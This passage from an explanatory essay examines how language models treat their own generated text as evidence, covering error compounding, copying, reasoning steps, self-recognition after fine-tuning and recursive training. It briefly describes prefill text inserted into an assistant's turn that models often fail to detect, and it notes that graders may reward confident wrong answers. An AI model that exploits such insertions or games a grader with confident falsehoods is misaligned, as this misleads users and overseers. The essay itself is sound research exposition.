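0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.299.

If it does so and conditions on the name as though a human had written it, its belief becomes

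0.285 / 0.299 = 0.95.

If the model treats the name as an intervention, its belief correctly stays at 0.3, because it has looked nothing up in the meantime.

The difference affects what the model writes next. Suppose human writers who put down the wrong name correct it half the time. A model that conditions on its own guess will write a correction with probability 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent. A model that treats the guess as an intervention will write one with probability 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent.

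Whether the model treats its own output as an intervention or conditions on it also affects how it responds to an objection. Suppose users who have read the paper ask "Are you sure?" after 80 percent of wrong names and 5 percent of right ones. After the question, the model that intervened lowers the probability it assigns to Maxwell from 30 percent to 3 percent. The model that conditioned lowers it from 95 percent to 56 percent, so Maxwell is still its most likely answer.

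As in the control tasks with informative observations, none of this matters much if the prompt already settles the question. A model that has seen the title page and is 99 percent sure of Maxwell becomes 99.98 percent sure when it conditions on his name.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant offers cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that the menu is tacos, and then offers cheeseburgers again. This example fits less well than the guessed author. An assistant that treated its own sentences as evidence would also count the sentence in which it agreed about the tacos, so the equations predict stubbornness more clearly than a return to cheeseburgers.

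### Errors that lead to more errors

In 2023 Muru Zhang, Ofir Press and others described how one false statement by a language model can lead to another. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured a related effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning.

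All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Mistakes also became more frequent as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically lower the later scores.

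One possible reason is that models do worse with longer texts, whatever the texts contain. Another is that mistakes in their earlier output make further mistakes more likely, which the researchers call self-conditioning. Comparing runs with many early mistakes to runs with few would not separate these explanations. The comparison would also be confounded, because a run with harder numbers might have more mistakes both early and late. So the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and set the share that were wrong. In Pearl's notation, they estimated the effect of do(errors in the history).

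Both explanations were partly right. After 99 turns of correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, and it fell further with each increase in the share of wrong answers. The researchers then tried several remedies.

Larger models handled long histories better. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse as the history contained more mistakes.

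Asking models to check their previous total before each turn gave mixed results. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checks used up the space available for text, and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3's reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, and showing fewer turns helped more. This works here because the latest total summarizes all the earlier turns. It would not work for a task where turn 90 depends on a detail from turn 3.

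The clearest improvement came from models trained to reason at length before answering. Qwen3's reasoning models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their history was entirely right or entirely wrong. Ordinary models prompted to write out their steps still did worse when their history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, may have made the reasoning models less inclined to continue a text in the most likely way. Another possible explanation is that the system deletes these models' earlier reasoning before each turn, so they start each sum afresh. The models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which fits the second explanation but does not exclude the first.

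The researchers also read failed runs from three more realistic tests of language models carrying out tasks. They judged that about 20, 33 and 48 percent of the failures looked like self-conditioning. These figures are much weaker evidence than the experiment, because they come from looking for descriptions of repeated mistakes, and a model can repeat a mistake simply because it lacks the knowledge to avoid it.

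### Careless writers, copied values and unfamiliar text

Self-conditioning is not obviously the same error as the one in the Maxwell example. The prompt contains the dictionary and every word to be added, so the model isn't missing any fact it needs to do the sum correctly. But the kind of writer who produced the text may be a hidden variable. Sinha and colleagues suggest something like this when they compare their result to a drift towards a "personality that makes errors."

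A small calculation shows how strong such an inference could be. Suppose nine in ten of the people who keep running totals are careful and get 1 percent of them wrong, while the rest are careless and get 30 percent wrong. After reading ten answers, an ideal predictor of human text would reach these conclusions:

| Wrong answers among the ten | Probability that the writer is careless | Predicted chance that the next answer is wrong |
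|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 13% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 86% | 26% |

These forecasts are correct for people. But a model that generates its next answer from the forecast will get about a quarter of its sums wrong after two mistakes, even though it could have done them correctly. It has treated its own mistakes as evidence about a writer who does not exist. This is self-delusion, with the writer taking the place of the paper's author. Mistakes can be evidence that a model is bad at a task, and an observer would be right to expect more of them, but the problem arises when a system outputs whatever it predicts.

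Copying is a simpler explanation for some persistent errors. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time. Each answer had to include a counter that went up by one. Without intervention, the model never got the counter wrong in 8,000 steps. Serval then edited one of the model's recorded answers, raising the counter by ten. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false number. When a line before each new message gave the last valid count, all 20 runs returned to the true value within two steps.

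The task required adding one to the previous number, so the model may have carried out its instructions correctly on a false premise. The scoring rule in the running-total experiment would count every later step as right. Serval's result therefore shows how an error can persist, but not that it leads to others. A model without any beliefs about hidden facts or careless bookkeepers would also make this kind of error.

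A model can keep copying a mistake after identifying it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) examined models given a failed attempt at a puzzle, such as the Game of 24, where the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. Even when a model correctly labeled the draft wrong, its new attempts generally still showed the draft's influence. In these cases, Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than with no draft, while GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse. Mistaking the draft for a correct one cannot explain the remaining influence, unless the model's verdict doesn't reflect what guides its answer.

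A third possibility is that a long list of mistakes is unlike anything in the training text, and models do badly on unfamiliar material. Imitators in racing games have the same problem when they drift into unfamiliar situations. The largest models coped well with a hundred turns of correct inserted answers, so insertion alone cannot be what makes a history harmful, but a mostly wrong history is stranger than a correct one. Serval found that odd text can do damage even without earlier errors. The counter failed in all 20 runs when a block of irrelevant text came before every message, and never failed without the block.

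The table below lists experiments that would tell these explanations apart. Each row gives one change to the history and the result we would expect under each explanation.

| Change to a history that contains errors | Hidden fact inferred | Careless writer inferred | Text copied | Text unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the missing fact elsewhere in the prompt | Harm disappears | Harm remains | Harm remains | Harm remains |
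| Replace the wrong answers with unrelated slips, such as misspellings | Harm disappears | Harm remains | Harm disappears | Harm may remain |
| Replace them with right answers in a strange format | Harm disappears | Harm disappears | Harm disappears | Harm remains |

The running-total experiment already resembles the first row because its prompt leaves out no facts, and the harm remained. Simple copying doesn't fully explain the harm either. Each turn brings a new word and a new total, so a model that repeated an old answer would usually fail whether that answer had been right or wrong. The careless writer and unfamiliar text are therefore likelier explanations, and the second row would help decide between them.

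A further experiment would present the same claim as coming from different sources. The sentence "The author is Maxwell" could appear in the model's own turn, in a message from someone who has read the paper, or in a message from someone who admits to guessing. On the invented numbers, a model that treats its own words as interventions should assign Maxwell a probability of 0.95 after the message from the person who has read the paper, but stay at 0.3 after its own guess or the other person's. A model that conditions on everything as ordinary human text would assign 0.95 after its own guess as well as after the message from the person who has read the paper. A model that merely copied whatever name it saw would also assign 0.95 in both cases, so the experiment needs to be paired with the first row of the table.

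*Pigeonholing* (2026) partly makes this comparison by exposing models to errors in their own earlier turns and to errors by the user. It tested whether the problems a model solved reliably with no errors in view were still the ones it solved best after seeing errors. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation between performance without and with errors was 0.52 for two of its own errors and 0.74 for one user error. For Gemma2 9B, the correlation fell from 0.30 after two of its own errors to about zero after ten, so initial confidence gave no protection. But a correlation does not measure how many more problems a model gets wrong. The two kinds of error also differ in number, so we cannot tell from these figures whether models give their own claims more or less weight than a user's.

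### Reasoning steps that carry results

A model should neither discard everything it has written nor rely on all of it. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. It then has to rely on those numbers to add them, and it should. It computed them from the question, which determines the right answer, rather than drawing them at random.

The multiplication example breaks a premise of the argument for expecting self-delusion, namely that the learner chose its action without the relevant information. Here θ is the true value of 17 × 20, and the model's output depends on it through the numbers in the prompt. The factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁) should therefore stay in the calculation, but it must describe how this model writes, not how people write. If the model gets such products right 98 percent of the time, it should be 98 percent sure of 340 after writing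 it, and if its guesses at authors are right 30 percent of the time, it should be 30 percent sure of Maxwell. For a pure guess, this gives the same answer as treating the word as an intervention.

A model could err by trusting a guess as though it were a calculation, or by ignoring a calculation it had just done. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested how models use their own reasoning steps. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. In 45 percent of cases the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error, and in 27 percent it corrected the error openly. In the other 28 percent it carried the error through to a wrong answer. A language model sorted the cases into these groups. When a mechanical rule sorted them instead, the last group rose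 to 43 percent.

The large first group has two possible explanations. The model may have detected the error without mentioning it, or it may have had the answer before it wrote the steps. In the second case, the model did not use the steps as evidence, so corrupting one could not make the answer worse.

In other experiments, reasoning text had more control over the model's actions. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze, where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction. The probability of its eventual choice rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. It rose in almost the same way before the model had named any direction as its decision, so the model was not merely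 repeating an announced choice. Typically, half of the reasoning came after the preference had settled.

When Okcu and colleagues transplanted the beginning of the reasoning from one decision into another, the forced choice followed the transplanted text. The model used this text even though it was about a different position in the maze and carried no computed result for the new decision. This resembles self-delusion in one respect, because the model gave the text the weight it would have deserved if it had arisen in the usual way. But nothing was hidden, since the map of the maze was in the prompt throughout. Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model chose a direction blocked by a wall, yet correctly reported the wall when asked separately. In those cases the model failed to turn information into action, so a better inference about the wall would not have prevented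 the mistakes.

### What later training changes

The equations describe a model that has learned only how people write, but assistants are trained further. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict chosen examples of good answers. In preference training, it learns which of two answers people or other models prefer. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives a reward based on the result.

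Fine-tuning on answers written by experts can reproduce the original problem. If an expert who knows the author writes "Maxwell" and the model learns to imitate the answer, it gets another example of a confidently stated name being correct. Reinforcement learning is different because it trains the model on the results of its own guesses, as researchers did when they retrained the padlock players on outcomes. If the reward penalises a wrong name and the confident paragraph after it, the model can learn to hedge, look the name up or withdraw it. But if the people or programs that score the answers cannot tell a wrong author from a right one, they may reward the confident paragraph.

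Models that have had such training also process their own text differently from other text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is near zero when a model is almost certain of the next token and higher when many tokens seem possible. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 when reading its own replies in a conversation and 1.74 when reading ordinary web pages, which is about as uncertain as an even choice among six tokens.

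Conversation may be more predictable than web pages, so the researchers also had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. Every model was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The version of Llama trained only to predict text showed no such difference. The difference was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

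G. and Lindsey followed the change through training in one family of models, OLMo-3. After supervised fine-tuning, the model was more certain on its own text only when that text appeared in the assistant's part of the conversation. After preference training, the difference appeared wherever the text was placed, and reinforcement learning widened it. The first two stages used other text, so a model evidently does not need to train on its own output to acquire the ability.

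Part of the mechanism seems to be surprise. The model has an internal measure of how improbable the latest token was under its own prediction, and changing this measure changes the entropy of what follows. Tokens from another writer are often improbable under the model's predictions, while those it generated itself seldom are.

Greater certainty after reading their own text doesn't show that these models have learned the difference between x₂ and do(x₂), because they may still give that text too much weight as evidence. G. and Lindsey found that trained models given an open-ended prompt had largely settled on a topic before writing the first token. A model with such a plan can properly be sure of its next words while remaining unsure whether they are true. To find out whether recognizing its own text keeps a model from treating its guesses as evidence, one would have to measure its belief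 about the author as well as its certainty about the next token.

Ortega and colleagues compare the missing distinction to a mechanism in the brain. When the brain sends a command to a muscle, it also sends a copy to the senses so that they can discount the expected result. Scientists think this may be why people cannot tickle themselves. A conversation format gives language models something similar by marking which turns belong to the user and which to the assistant. But anyone who controls the input can insert text into the assistant's turn, so the markers can mislead. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Mahajan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 about such insertions. It detected only 9 to 35 percent of those that contradicted its usual preferences, though it raised no false alarms.

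The markers also don't distinguish a guess from a calculation within the same turn. To tell them apart, a model would need a record of how it arrived at each statement, or would have to work the statement out again.

### Training on recycled text

The error can outlast a single conversation if the model's text becomes training data. Suppose the model that guessed "Maxwell" publishes its answer as an article. A second model starts with the same belief of 0.3, trains on the article as though a knowledgeable person had written it, and raises its belief to 0.95. It then writes an article that names Maxwell with probability 0.91. If it does, a third model that reads both articles and treats them as independent testimony reaches a belief of 0.999.

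Nobody has checked the title page. The chance that Maxwell wrote the paper is still 0.3, so in seven cases out of ten this chain leaves the model nearly certain of something false. More generally, Ortega and colleagues write that a model which learns again from its own text "will only confirm the model's biases". Gathering more such text makes the error worse, because the model counts each new article as further evidence.

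A person who writes the wrong author's name may still go on to describe the right author's laboratory or cite the paper correctly, and a reader can notice the mismatch. When a language model generates the wrong name, it chooses later words to fit the mistake. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) describes this in terms of the two roles that a token plays in training. The model learns to predict the token, and it also uses the token to predict what comes next. A token in observed text, unlike a generated one, has to fit a continuation that does not depend on the model's choice.

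The researchers replaced parts of the training text with generated passages or random tokens, using the replacements either as text to predict or as context, but not both at once. Generated text did less damage than random tokens when it was the text to predict, but more when it was context for predicting other text. A fluent passage also disrupted prediction of the first human token after it more than random tokens did, possibly because a model can learn to disregard obvious noise, while a fluent passage looks like a reliable guide to what follows. The experiment suggests that fluency can make text harmful to learn from, though it concerns prediction in general and does not test whether false claims gain credibility.

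Evidence from outside the model breaks the loop. It can come from a librarian who checks the author, a program that runs the generated code, or a user who reports that an answer failed. Text selected by such checks is closer to the computed steps of a multiplication, because the selection depends on what is true. A record of which texts a model wrote would also help, because a later learner could then leave out the factor that treats the name as testimony. Having another model select the most convincing articles would not help unless that model knew something about the paper.

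This problem is distinct from model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose variety. Sampling alone can cause collapse. Suppose a rare but correct spelling occurs in one document in 1,000, and a model learns this frequency exactly and then generates 1,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them contains the spelling. The successor then can't learn it, and neither can the models after it.

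In that example, the spelling vanished by chance, not through a false inference, and with 100,000 generated documents it would almost certainly have survived. The belief in Maxwell grew because each model treated a guess as testimony, which would have happened even if every model had learned its training text perfectly. Larger samples, or a steady share of human text, can therefore preserve rare spellings even if nobody verifies a single statement. But they won't correct the belief about the paper's author unless some of the people who wrote the human text had looked at the title page.
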